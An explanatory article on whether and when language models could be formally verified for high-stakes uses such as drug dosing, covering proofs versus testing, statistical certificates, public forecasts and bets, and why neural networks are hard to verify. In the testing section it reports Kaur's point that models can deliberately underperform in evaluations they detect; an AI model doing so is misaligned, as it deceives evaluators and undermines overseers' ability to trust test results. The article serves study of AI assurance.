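# When could language models be formally verified for high-stakes use?

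## What would it mean to formally verify a language model?

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written requirement in every case the requirement covers. Engineers use it where failure is very expensive or kills people. *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) lists aerospace, autonomous driving and medical devices as examples. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are difficult to verify because their behaviour is determined by billions of numbers set during training rather than by rules that someone wrote down. No known published proof covers the general behaviour of such a model. People who work on the problem disagree about whether one is years away, decades away or impossible, though some of the disagreement disappears once they each state exactly what should be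 proved.

### The model as a mathematical object

Underneath the chat window, a language model is a function. A text goes in as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and out comes a probability for every token in the vocabulary: how likely each one is to come next. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, write this as

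M : V^C → Δ(V)

where V is the vocabulary, C is the number of tokens the model takes in at once, and Δ(V) is the set of all ways to share out a total probability of 1 among the tokens. The learned numbers inside M, called the weights, stay fixed after training, so the same text gives the same probabilities each time (small rounding differences between chips aside). Chance comes in afterwards. A sampling routine picks one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and calls the function again, until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit.

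The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives 0.9 to "40" and then 0.8 to "mg", it answers "40 mg" with probability 0.72. The probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt is therefore exactly the sum of the probabilities of all the harmful responses. No computer can calculate this sum by going through every possible response, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different responses of twenty tokens.

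### Proof and testing on ten lines of code

The terms are easier to learn on something small. This program limits a drug dose:

```
def cap(dose, limit):
    # both are whole numbers of milligrams
    # required: limit >= 0
    if dose < 0:
        result = 0
    elif dose > limit:
        result = limit
    else:
        result = dose
    return result
```

A specification is a requirement written in a formal language, precise enough that nobody has to interpret it. Here it could be that 0 ≤ cap(*dose*, *limit*) ≤ *limit* for every whole number *dose* and every whole number *limit* ≥ 0. The proof has three cases, which together cover all these inputs. If the dose is negative, the result is 0, which lies between 0 and the limit because the limit is at least 0. If the dose is above the limit, the result is the limit. Otherwise, the dose is already in the permitted range, and the program returns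 it unchanged.

A tester would run the program on some inputs and look at the results. If each number is 64 bits, there are more than 10^38 permitted pairs, and a machine trying a billion pairs a second would need over 10^21 years to try them all. The proof takes a few lines because each case covers a whole region of inputs.

It also leaves gaps. A program that returns 0 for every input meets the same specification but would treat nobody. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that the usual tools can establish that a program satisfies its specification but give little help in judging whether the specification captures what people meant. A subtler gap is that the proof covers only whole numbers. If a programmer passes in decimals, the computer's format for them includes a special value, "not a number", for which every comparison is false. Both of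 the program's tests then come out false, and the value passes through unchanged.

Software can search for such proofs automatically. A method for doing this is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every question of its kind. A script that tries a thousand inputs and then prints "proved" is unsound. A checker that stores only a range of possible values for each variable is sound but incomplete. In the last branch of the program, it can record that the dose and the limit are each at least 0, but not that the dose is no larger than the limit. It therefore can't confirm the upper bound and returns "unknown", even though the property is true. Methods that are both sound and complete exist for programs as simple as this one.

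### What a clean test record is worth

Most software is never formally verified, and most of it is good enough. The argument for formal verification starts with calculations about rare failures.

Suppose a model fails on each trial independently, with probability *p*. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which for large *n* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the failure rate were any higher, the chance of a clean record would be less than one in twenty. So after *n* trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The rule has been used in medicine for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with zero deaths.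 *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hypothetical hospital that puts low-risk heart patients in beds without monitors and sees no cardiac arrest among the first 100. The rule sets the upper limit there at 3 percent, which is a worrying rate for cardiac arrests.

The rule requires about 300 clean trials to show a failure rate below 1 in 100, three million for one in a million, and three billion for one in a billion. Even a model with a true failure rate of one in two billion, half the last of these limits, would have only a 22 percent chance of getting through three billion trials without a failure. A test that tolerates a few failures has to be longer. For the same model, the interval formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives roughly 7.7 billion trials.

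Tests still have value despite this, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, objects to people who conclude otherwise. Kaur calculates that a model that fails 1 percent of the time has less than a 5 percent chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, has enough prompts to meet this standard. But a clean run on the same 520 prompts provides very little evidence about rarer harms. It multiplies the odds that the harm rate is 0.1 percent, rather than 0.05 percent, by only 0.77.

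How rare failures must be depends on the use. A dosing tool that makes a hundred million proposals a year and overdoses one patient in a million harms a hundred people a year. That rate might be acceptable in a hospital where a pharmacist reads every proposal, but an unattended pump would need a lower one. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which is the order of magnitude used in aviation. A single copy of such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours, or over a million years, before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

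They allowed one exception. A system that receives only one input a day, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second, needs about sixteen months of testing. A dosing model partly fits this description, since its developers can run many copies much faster than patients arrive. But someone must also decide whether each answer was right, as Butler and Finelli point out. At a minute per dose, three billion judgements would take one pharmacist 5,700 years of nonstop work. An automatic check is quicker, but the test then covers only what that check can detect.

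The trials also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Wright describe operational testing, in which the test cases have the same statistical properties as the inputs the software will meet in service. For safety-critical software the run must be free of failures, and after a failure the engineers have to remove the fault and test again. With a language model the repair is usually more training, which changes the weights, so strictly speaking the old trials tested a different function. Kaur adds that models can underperform on purpose in evaluations they detect, in which case the test record describes only the model's behaviour under test. A proof for a stated set of inputs holds regardless of which of them occur in use, or how often.

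### Five things "a verified language model" can mean

A hospital might use a language model to read a patient's record and propose a dose of an antibiotic. The hospital's one firm requirement is that the dose must not exceed the maximum its drug rulebook sets for the patient's weight and kidney function. If the supplier says the model "has been verified", that could mean any of five things.

The most ambitious is *a proof about the weights*, which shows that the trained network has the property for all inputs in a stated set. The set might be every record that fills in a fixed form, with a body weight from 40 to 150 kilograms and a kidney value in some range. The last step of a standard model gives every token a probability above zero, so no proof could show that a model that samples freely "never proposes an overdose". A proof could instead show that the probability of an overdose is below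 some figure, or that choosing the likeliest token at each step never produces one. It would then hold for every patient whose record fits the form, including patients nobody had thought of. It would not cover records with free-text notes, and it would not show that the rulebook is right or that a dose below the ceiling would help the patient.

Nobody has such a proof for a capable model. *Formal Methods for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 46 studies and listed language models among the topics for future research. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised for the US National Science Foundation, calls strong bounds for language models difficult to achieve in practice. Proofs do exist for one prompt at a time. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that explores a model's likeliest responses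 first, adds up the probabilities of those that pass and those that fail a fixed check, and counts everything unexplored as undecided. The true probability of passing must lie between the total that passed and that total plus the undecided remainder. The program took about two minutes a prompt on models with 4 to 70 billion weights, with responses of at most 16 or 32 tokens. The hospital's problem suits this method unusually well because a dose is a short answer and a ceiling is easy to check. However, the tests used a loose standard, counting a prompt as safe if the response had at least a 90 percent probability of passing.

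A *statistical certificate* is a bound on the probability of failure, estimated from samples and held with a stated confidence. In *Lumos* (2025), Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues draw prompts independently from a specified distribution, count the acceptable responses, and compute an interval that contains the true rate with, say, 95 percent confidence. If the hospital draws 3,000 records at random from last year's files and sees no overdose, the 3/*n* rule puts the overdose rate below 1 in 1,000 at that confidence. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a more flexible scheme, which keeps a running upper bound on the chance of meeting a failure not seen before and ends the test when the bound drops below a threshold. Chaudhary and colleagues consider statistical certificates the strongest guarantee attainable for models in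 real use, because proofs from the weights do not scale and the makers of leading models keep their weights private. They also call the method formal. The interval does rest on a theorem, but the theorem is about an average over last year's files, so it gives no assurance about any single patient or about a children's ward that opens next spring.

With *a proof-checked output*, the model delivers each answer with a proof that an independent program checks. The dosing model would supply the dose, the ceiling and the steps that lead from the record to the ceiling. If the check fails, nobody sees the dose. Every dose that passes respects the ceiling as the rules and the record define it, however unreliable the model is. But the model may fail the check so often that it is useless, and a dangerous dose can pass if someone enters a weight in pounds instead of kilograms. Translating a request into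 formal language can also introduce errors. Zhang and colleagues show a model turning a request to schedule a meeting into constraints for a solver, a program that finds solutions to logical formulas. The first draft recorded when each of the three people was free but not when they were unavailable, so the solver could have returned a day on which only one of them had said they were available, because that day would have satisfied the formulas.

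*A verified surrounding system* is software proved to limit what an unverified model can cause. The ten-line program above is an example. Placed between the model and an infusion pump, it guarantees that the pump never receives a number above the limit, whatever the model writes and even if the model is replaced. The proposals called guaranteed safe AI extend this idea from a dose limit to a formal description of the world in which a system acts. The limit has to be right, and staff must not be able to bypass the program by entering a dose by hand. Blocking bad actions also doesn't ensure a good outcome, since a patient on a capped dose can still get too little of the drug, or the wrong drug. A survey of the field, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), highlights a study of models that carry out transactions with software tools, in which intercepting most of the unsafe steps did not reliably lead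 to safe completion of the task.

Finally, there is *verified infrastructure*: compilers, kernels, operating systems and chips that run the model and have been proved correct. For the hospital, this would mean that the machine computes the function the weights define, and that another program on the same server cannot alter the weights or the record unnoticed. If that function yields an overdose, the machine will still compute it. Verified infrastructure is mostly useful in combination with a proof about the weights, because that proof covers the mathematical function but doesn't show that the hardware computes it.

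"Verification" also has two other meanings outside this subject. It can mean confirming which model produced an output, for instance when the hospital wants to know that the answer came from the version it approved and not from a cheaper substitute. In arms control, it means checking that the parties to a treaty comply with it, which for AI could involve inspecting data centres or counting chips. Both kinds of verification can succeed even if nobody has proved anything about the model's behaviour.

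### What a forecast has to name

The prediction that "language models will be formally verified by 2035" could mean several things. If a verified surrounding system counts, it has already come true, since anyone can wrap a model in ten lines of verified code. If proofs about single short prompts count, Wadhwa and colleagues have provided some. If it means proving that a general chatbot will never give a patient harmful advice, no date can be assessed until someone defines harmful advice in a formal language.

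A usable forecast therefore specifies its target (one of the five things above), the property, such as "no dose above the ceiling", and the set of inputs, or for a statistical certificate the distribution they come from. It also specifies the standard of acceptance: whether a bound at 95 percent confidence will do, how small a failure probability must be, and whether an independent program has to check the proof. The detailed conditions of a guarantee matter just as much. Wadhwa and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the exact weights they examined, the prompts they studied, one sampling setting, a maximum response length and a tolerance below which they leave responses unresolved. Changing the sampling setting alone can change the result. Nazeri and colleagues drew responses from one model to one prompt at two temperatures (temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens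 the probabilities before sampling). They saw no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

A fully specified forecast might be that, by a certain year, someone will publish a machine-checked proof that a particular dosing model, always choosing its most likely token, proposes no dose above the ceiling for any record on the hospital's fixed form. People can disagree about the year. If the proof had to cover every possible text instead, the claim about the model would very probably be false, because a text can tell the model to copy out a large number, and no sound method can prove a false claim.

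## What dates and odds have been given?

Public forecasts about proving AI systems safe are much less precise than the one about the dosing model, and most give no year. The most optimistic ones mainly concern programs that AI systems would write, so they are little help in judging when anyone will prove something about a language model's weights.

### "Soon", in 2023

The optimistic case goes back to *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who works on AI safety. They argue that people can build very powerful AI systems that provably meet human requirements, and that this "will soon be technically feasible". They give no year, so nobody can show that the claim is wrong, but after three years nothing like the system they describe exists.

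That system is meant to produce proof-checked outputs and verified infrastructure, and has little to do with verifying a chatbot. Its main part is proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Chips would run only programs that come with a machine-checkable proof that running them will satisfy a specification. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that these programs will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models "appear far too messy to lend themselves to easy formal verification". In the hospital, the language model would never propose a dose itself but would help write an ordinary dosing program, which the hospital would run after an independent checker had verified its proof.

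Their main reason for optimism is that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python. Finding a proof is a search through strings of symbols, and AI systems had become extremely good at searching through possible moves in chess and Go. OpenAI's GPT-f proved 56.5 percent of Metamath's theorems in 2020, and a system from Meta proved 82.6 percent in 2022. Splitting a proof into parts makes the search much shorter. With two choices for every symbol, a proof of 40 symbols has 2^40 candidates, or about a trillion. Two halves of 20 symbols have 2^20 candidates each, or about two million altogether. But the search is only this short if you find the right halfway statement, which can be the hardest part.

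These percentages apply to only one of the four jobs in the plan. The other three are discovering the algorithm, writing the specification and producing the code. Neural networks are already good at discovering algorithms, but the algorithms are hidden in their weights. An AI system might write down its own knowledge as code, but Tegmark and Omohundro admit that this could require human-level general intelligence, in which case it might come too late to control the first systems that have it. A second AI system could instead work out the algorithm from the weights. This is called mechanistic interpretability, and in 2023 people still did most of it by hand.

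### "About two years away", in 2024

Omohundro returned to the subject a year later with Ben Goldhaber, this time giving dates. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), posted on the forum LessWrong on 10 August, reports that many researchers in the field thought AI theorem proving at the level of people with PhDs was "likely about two years away", or around August 2026.

This forecast has held up well. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were producing new research-level mathematics, some of it with machine-checked proofs. The forecast can't be scored exactly because "the level of human PhD's" isn't tied to a specific test.

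The post also contains a forecast about software. In 2024 a team might have needed a year to design, build and test a system that uses AI to control an industrial process safely. Goldhaber and Omohundro wrote that in two years an AI tool "may be able to" produce a verified implementation in an afternoon. The word "may" makes the forecast hard to score, and the afternoon doesn't include the time needed to write the specification.

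Goldhaber and Omohundro described a "potential positive scenario" for 2025 in which groups would take Llama 4, Meta's next open model, and train it further to write verified software and hardware designs. People around the world would give it their existing code and get back proved replacements, and software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. Chipmakers would use it to design provably secure chips for every function. Governments would sign treaties enforced by hardware, and AI chips would run only constrained models. Meta did release Llama 4 in 2025, but the rest did not happen. It would be unfair to count the scenario as a failed prediction, since they presented it as a possibility and gave it no probability, but it shows how quickly they thought the world might change once the tools existed.

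A commenter under the post expected much slower progress. Even with powerful AI assistance, the commenter's "pretty confident lower bound" on the effort needed was a Manhattan project of five to ten years, which means 2029 to 2034 at the earliest, counting from August 2024. This estimate is also for infrastructure. Omohundro replied that AI systems would do most of the work. The commenter accepted this, but worried about getting people to change how they work, such as getting programmers to use formal verification, and about replacing existing infrastructure, especially physical equipment. Omohundro agreed that human responses were the great unknown. He said programmers wouldn't need to learn formal verification, only to realise that it matters and have AI systems do it, but he suspected that the big shifts would come only after AI had caused disasters.

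The evidence so far supports the commenter. Theorem proving advanced about as fast as the optimists expected, but the world's software and chips have not been rebuilt on anything close to the 2025 scenario's schedule. A forecaster who was right about theorem proving could therefore still be wrong by many years about when hospitals will run formally verified systems.

### "Completely intractable", and impossible in principle

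The sceptics give even fewer dates. Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests Python programs on randomly generated inputs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (October 2024), he said that model weights are "just completely intractable to reason about". He thinks even a very small model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for formal verification tools to handle usefully. He also objected to proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact.

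Hatfield-Dodds was talking about proofs about the weights that establish useful, higher-level properties, which he contrasted with trivial facts such as that token probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Since his claim has no time limit, a single good proof could refute it. The closest attempt, by Wadhwa and colleagues a year later, reached much larger models but covered only single prompts and very short responses. Hatfield-Dodds's claim still stands for proofs that cover a large set of prompts to a capable model, but "completely intractable" has turned out to be too strong for a single short prompt.

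Hatfield-Dodds mentioned a number of years only once, when discussing Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines should not operate without a proof of safety. He said that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists do not even know what all of human DNA does. The figure is surely rhetorical. The difficulty also has nothing to do with neural networks, because a sequence designed by a human chemist would be just as hard to prove safe.

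A still more ambitious goal is to prove that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, will be good. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, answers "No" and describes such a proof as "probably not possible even in principle". The site accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superintelligence. The argument is that a proof about real-world behaviour depends on a theory of the real world, which might be wrong. The page's example is rowhammer, an attack on computer memory. An engineer might prove from the circuit diagram that a program cannot change memory cell 2. But if the program rapidly changes cells 1 and 3 on either side, it can disturb cell 2 electromagnetically and change it without writing to it.

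This argument does not rule out a proof about the weights. Whether a function ever gives a dose above the ceiling, for any record on a fixed form, is a mathematical question, and no discovery in physics could change the answer. Physics matters for concluding that the machine in the hospital will behave like the function, or that the patient will be fine. Someone can therefore accept the whole argument and still expect a proof about the dosing model by 2035.

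### The bet that nobody took

Hatfield-Dodds also offered, in the comments on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, to bet against some of the fourteen projects listed at the end of the post. He would stake up to $10,000 at odds of up to 10 to 1 if someone accepted by the end of 2024. The bets would resolve by the end of 2026 or at another agreed time.

One of the projects was a library of formal specifications for all the popular statistical and machine-learning methods, "with a range of provable bounds on behavior". Hatfield-Dodds bet that nobody would produce such a library with nontrivial bounds. His reasons were that the chips used for AI do not always give identical results and that models use several number formats.

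If the library had probability *p* of appearing, someone who staked $1,000 against his $10,000 would have an expected gain of 10,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) dollars, which is zero when *p* = 1/11, or about 9 percent. Anyone who gave the library even a one in eight chance had a good reason to accept, but nobody in the discussion did. Omohundro answered that he was not into betting and was claiming that the projects should happen, which is different from predicting that they will. He added that he saw no huge barriers to them and disputed the point about number formats.

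The lack of takers is weak evidence, because few people will have read the offer and the two sides would first have had to agree on what "nontrivial" means. Someone may also have accepted privately. Even if someone had built the library in time, it would not have contained a verified language model. A proof about a model's weights would need a formal specification of how that type of network computes its outputs, but the hospital would still have to prove that its own model, with its own weights, respects the ceiling.

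### $10,000 against $1,000 on a lock

The bet that went ahead was about another project on the list, a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. Hatfield-Dodds predicted that nobody would attempt it, or that the attempt would fail in design, in manufacture, or because someone picked the lock. He called the project a "beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". Guaranteed safe AI relies on formal models of physical things, proofs about those models, and real objects that behave as the proofs require. A lock would test all three on a small scale. Goldhaber agreed, and staked $1,000 against $10,000.

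Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet unless three things exist by the end of 2026: a formally verified design for a mechanical lock, a proof that it cannot be mechanically picked, and at least three consistent physical copies. If they do, lockpickers have until the end of 2027 to try to pick it, for instance in an open challenge at the hacker conference Defcon. Hatfield-Dodds wins if someone succeeds, and Goldhaber wins if experts make credible attempts and fail. If it is unclear whether the lock was actually manufactured, or if no credible expert tries to pick it, each man gives half his stake to a charity they agree on.

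They also agreed that the design must allow at least a thousand different keys and that the lockpickers must be able to study it in advance, because a lock that is safe only while its design is secret would prove little. Goldhaber at first saw no need for three copies, but he agreed after Hatfield-Dodds pointed out that someone might bend a part a few hours into the challenge, leaving a lock that even the right key couldn't open. Raemon, who helps run LessWrong, agreed to arbitrate and expected to follow a majority vote of the site's team.

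Goldhaber again breaks even with a 1/11 chance of winning, as long as the charity outcome is very unlikely. If that outcome has probability *q*, he loses $500 in those cases instead of $1,000, and the break-even probability falls to 1/11 − *q*/22. With a 20 percent chance of the charity outcome, he needs only about an 8 percent chance of winning. Leaving the charity outcome aside, Hatfield-Dodds should expect to win with a probability of at least 10/11, or about 91 percent.

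By mid-April 2025, Goldhaber had written that his probability had "fallen below 10%". He had expected at least one relevant project combining physical and digital security to start within six months, and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI assistance alone might achieve. The bet could still have been a reasonable one for him, since a probability below 10% could be on either side of the break-even point. In a separate comment, he rejected the charge that guaranteed safe AI was vaporware. He said that no researcher he knew of had promised significant projects for 2024, and that the British funding agency ARIA and others were paying for projects that should serve as tests. He added that several researchers were working on concepts while they waited for better autoformalization and AI-assisted coding.

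Neither man had posted a result in the discussion by July 2026. The first deadline is 31 December 2026.

The outcome of the bet should change people's minds very little about language models. Goldhaber lowered his probability because nobody had started, so a win for Hatfield-Dodds might show only that no one wanted to pay for the lock. A win for Goldhaber would be more interesting because it would show that a proof about a physical model can hold up when experts attack the real object, which matters for verified infrastructure. But a lock has few moving parts, while a language model has billions of weights. Even for a lock, the commenters were unsure what counts as "picking". One asked whether it includes using an electronic device shaped like a key, with pressure sensors and cuts of adjustable depth.

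A smaller bet is about how far proof checkers can be trusted. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max and Thomas have staked $256 on a prediction about AI-written proofs that exploit a bug in Lean, a widely used proof assistant.

### What 53 experts thought $10 million could buy

Bets between a few people on a forum are a poor guide to what the field thinks. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), carried out for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, invited 515 researchers to rate areas of AI safety and security research. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them responded, each rating the areas they knew. To measure tractability, the survey asked how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that spending about $10 million on an area over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements". For importance, it asked whether solving an area's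 core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Raters | Rank among 76 areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 | 4 |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 12 | 45 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11 | 54 |

The rank comes from multiplying the two averages. A tractability of 3.09 is almost exactly neutral, so on average these eleven people neither agreed nor disagreed that the money would bring clear progress in formal verification.

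Raters disagreed more about verifiable architectures than about any other area, with a variance of 2.97 for tractability. That is a standard deviation of 1.7 points on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with about 1.4 if they had picked numbers at random. Some evidently thought $10 million would achieve a lot, while others thought it would achieve almost nothing.

None of this gives a date, because researchers could make measurable progress in two years and still be decades away from verifying a capable model. A low score could just mean that $10 million is too little. With eleven or twelve raters, a few different answers would have moved the averages noticeably.

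None of these forecasters cites a prediction market or survey that puts a date on a verified language model, though some quote forecasts of other events. Tegmark and Omohundro quote 2023 median estimates from the forecasting site Metaculus for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which were 2027 or 2032 depending on the definition. Goldhaber and Omohundro quote a market on Manifold that gave a 29 percent chance of an AI "warning shot" before 20 October 2026. They cite it because they expect a serious AI-powered attack to create a sudden demand for proved infrastructure, and they wanted plans to be ready by then.

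### Where the two sides disagree

The optimists and Hatfield-Dodds hold similar views about verifying the weights themselves. Tegmark and Omohundro find language models too messy for easy verification, and Hatfield-Dodds finds them intractable. Omohundro also said in the discussion that trying to bound the behaviour of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, may not be fruitful. So the optimists' "soon" should not be read as a forecast of a proof about a large language model's weights.

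Forecasters disagree about whether proved programs can replace the models. Tegmark and Omohundro think that neural networks are special only in how they learn. Once a network has found a good algorithm, verified ordinary code should be able to run it just as well. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so some tasks would always be left to the networks. One commenter thought that demanding a proof for every potentially dangerous application was "near certain to be cripplingly uncompetitive". If Tegmark and Omohundro are right, a hospital will never need a verified language model because it can use a verified program instead. Otherwise, many people will keep using unverified models for high-stakes work unless the law forbids it. Tegmark and Omohundro want such a law, which would require makers of powerful chips to block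 any code that lacks a proof.

People also disagree about how much of the physical world a proof can cover. Omohundro also used rowhammer as an example, but he drew the opposite conclusion from the one on the If Anyone Builds It site. He argued that engineers should extend the formal model to the electromagnetic and material physics of the memory chip, then prove which access patterns are dangerous. The sceptics expect any such model to leave out some other effect. They also doubt that anyone can write an adequate safety specification for something as open-ended as a biology laboratory.

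The forecasts also depend on what takes the most time. Better AI systems could shorten the wait from decades to years, as Omohundro expects, if writing proofs is the slowest step. Faster theorem provers will help much less if replacing equipment and persuading organisations to change take longer.

Finally, they disagree about whether a proof is necessary. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. They infer that, because computers have a finite number of states, a safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a powerful enough AI system may well find out how. But the guaranteed proof could amount to checking every state, which no one could ever finish. A system can therefore be safe even if nobody ever finds the proof. Hatfield-Dodds wants to combine formal verification with experiments and whatever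 else works in practice. On that view, a hospital might reasonably use a dosing model years before anyone can prove much about it.

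## Why is it hard to prove anything about a trained language model?

A proof about the weights has to cover far more cases than anyone could list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, different prompts of 100 tokens. The proof must therefore cover enormous sets of prompts in a single step, as the proof about the ten-line dosing program did for each of its three cases. The programmer had written those cases into the code. A trained network contains no such list of cases, so a verifier (here, a program that searches for proofs) has to work out how to divide up the inputs itself.

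Very small input sets are an exception. If the hospital's form asked only for a body weight from 40 to 150 kilograms and a kidney value from 1 to 150, both in whole numbers, there would be 16,650 possible records. The hospital could run the model on all of them, always taking the most likely token, and the complete list of results would be a proof. Ten more questions with 20 possible answers each would raise the number of records to about 1.7 × 10^17. Running the model on all of them at a thousand records a second would take over five million years.

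### Bounding two neurons by hand

An ordinary neural network repeats two kinds of step. It multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, then applies a simple bent or curved function to the total. Verification research mostly uses the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Here is a network with one input and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

Suppose x can be any number from −1 to 1, and the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, limits that the network's values cannot exceed for a given set of inputs. The simplest version stores a lowest and a highest value for each quantity:

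- x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, and so does ReLU(x + 1).
- x lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1.
- The difference is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

The result, [−1, 2], is correct but too loose to prove the requirement. For y to equal 2, x would have to be 1 in the first neuron and at most 0 in the second. That can't happen because both neurons receive the same x, but the intervals don't include that information.

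Linear relaxation fixes the problem by keeping each quantity between two straight-line functions of x. The first neuron is easy, since x + 1 is never negative here and ReLU(x + 1) is exactly x + 1. The second neuron bends at 0. Its graph lies above the line x and below the line (x + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends of the range. So

y ≤ (x + 1) − x = 1

y ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2 ≥ 0

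This gives [0, 1], which is the true range, and proves the requirement. The lines have to be chosen well, though. ReLU(x) also lies above the constant line 0, but using that line would give only y ≤ x + 1, so the upper limit on y would be 2.

### Splitting the problem

Often no choice of lines is good enough. If the first neuron computes ReLU(x + 0.5) instead, the true range of y is [0, 0.5]. Both neurons now bend somewhere between −1 and 1, and even the best pairs of lines give a wider range, [−0.25, 0.75].

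Branch and bound deals with this by dividing the inputs and bounding each part separately. For x from 0 to 1, both neurons pass their inputs through unchanged, so y is exactly 0.5. For x from −1 to 0, the second neuron outputs 0, and the first outputs between 0 and (x + 1)/2, which is at most 0.5. The two parts together give the true range, [0, 0.5]. If a part were still undecided, the verifier would split it again.

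For ReLU networks, this method is complete as well as sound, at least with exact arithmetic. Once the verifier has fixed which side of its bend each neuron is on, the network is linear on that part of the inputs, and its output is easy to bound. But *n* neurons have up to 2^*n* combinations of sides.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the difficulty isn't just a weakness of one method. NP-completeness puts the problem in the same class as many famously hard puzzles, and the proof works because a network can encode a logic puzzle. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 0 when all three are 0, and 1 otherwise. A single neuron can therefore compute "a or b or c". A larger network can combine thousands of such conditions, using extra neurons to force its inputs close to 0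 or 1. Determining whether its output can reach a certain value then means determining whether the puzzle has a solution, and nobody knows a method that solves all such puzzles quickly.

### What the result means for one network

NP-completeness describes how the work grows across all possible networks. Unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false, every exact verifier has a running time that, on some networks, grows faster than any polynomial in their size. The result doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify. In the two-neuron example, one of the four combinations is impossible, because x cannot be positive while x + 0.5 is negative. More generally, *n* ReLUs side by side with a single input can have at most *n* + 1 of the 2^*n* combinations.

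Katz and colleagues took advantage of this. Their program treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, lets their values temporarily break the ReLU's rule, and corrects them as it searches for a counterexample. It splits a neuron into two cases only when these corrections fail. They tested it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which allows up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. The program still proved several properties, including that the network always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

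Those networks each took in five numbers. A prompt of 100 tokens enters Llama 3.1 405B, a large model Meta released in 2024, as 100 lists of 16,384 numbers each, or about 1.6 million numbers in all. Cutting the range of every number in half once would divide the space of possible inputs into more than 2^1,600,000 parts.

The worst case also limits what better theorem provers can do. Once someone has found a violation, anyone can easily check it by running the network on that input, but showing that no violation exists can be much harder. Most computer scientists believe that some true statements of this kind have no short proof for any AI system to find. Nobody knows whether statements about useful properties of trained language models are among them.

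### What transformers add

In the networks described so far, every multiplication involves a fixed weight. Transformers also multiply two numbers that both depend on the prompt. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It scores an earlier token by multiplying each number in the current token's query by the matching number in the earlier token's key and adding up the products. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, and the layer outputs the average of the values, weighted by those numbers.

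*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), which introduced the first verifier for transformers, identified attention's products and divisions of uncertain quantities as a central difficulty. If a and b each lie between −1 and 1, then ab ≤ 1 is a correct limit, but it is off by 2 when a = 1 and b = −1, and no other linear limit has a smaller worst error. For any two ranges, the worst error of a linear limit is at least half the product of their widths, so making both ranges ten times wider makes this minimum a hundred times larger. The error for a ReLU grows only in proportion to the width of its input range. Many recent language models also multiply pairs of computed numbers outside attention, in their feed-forward layers.

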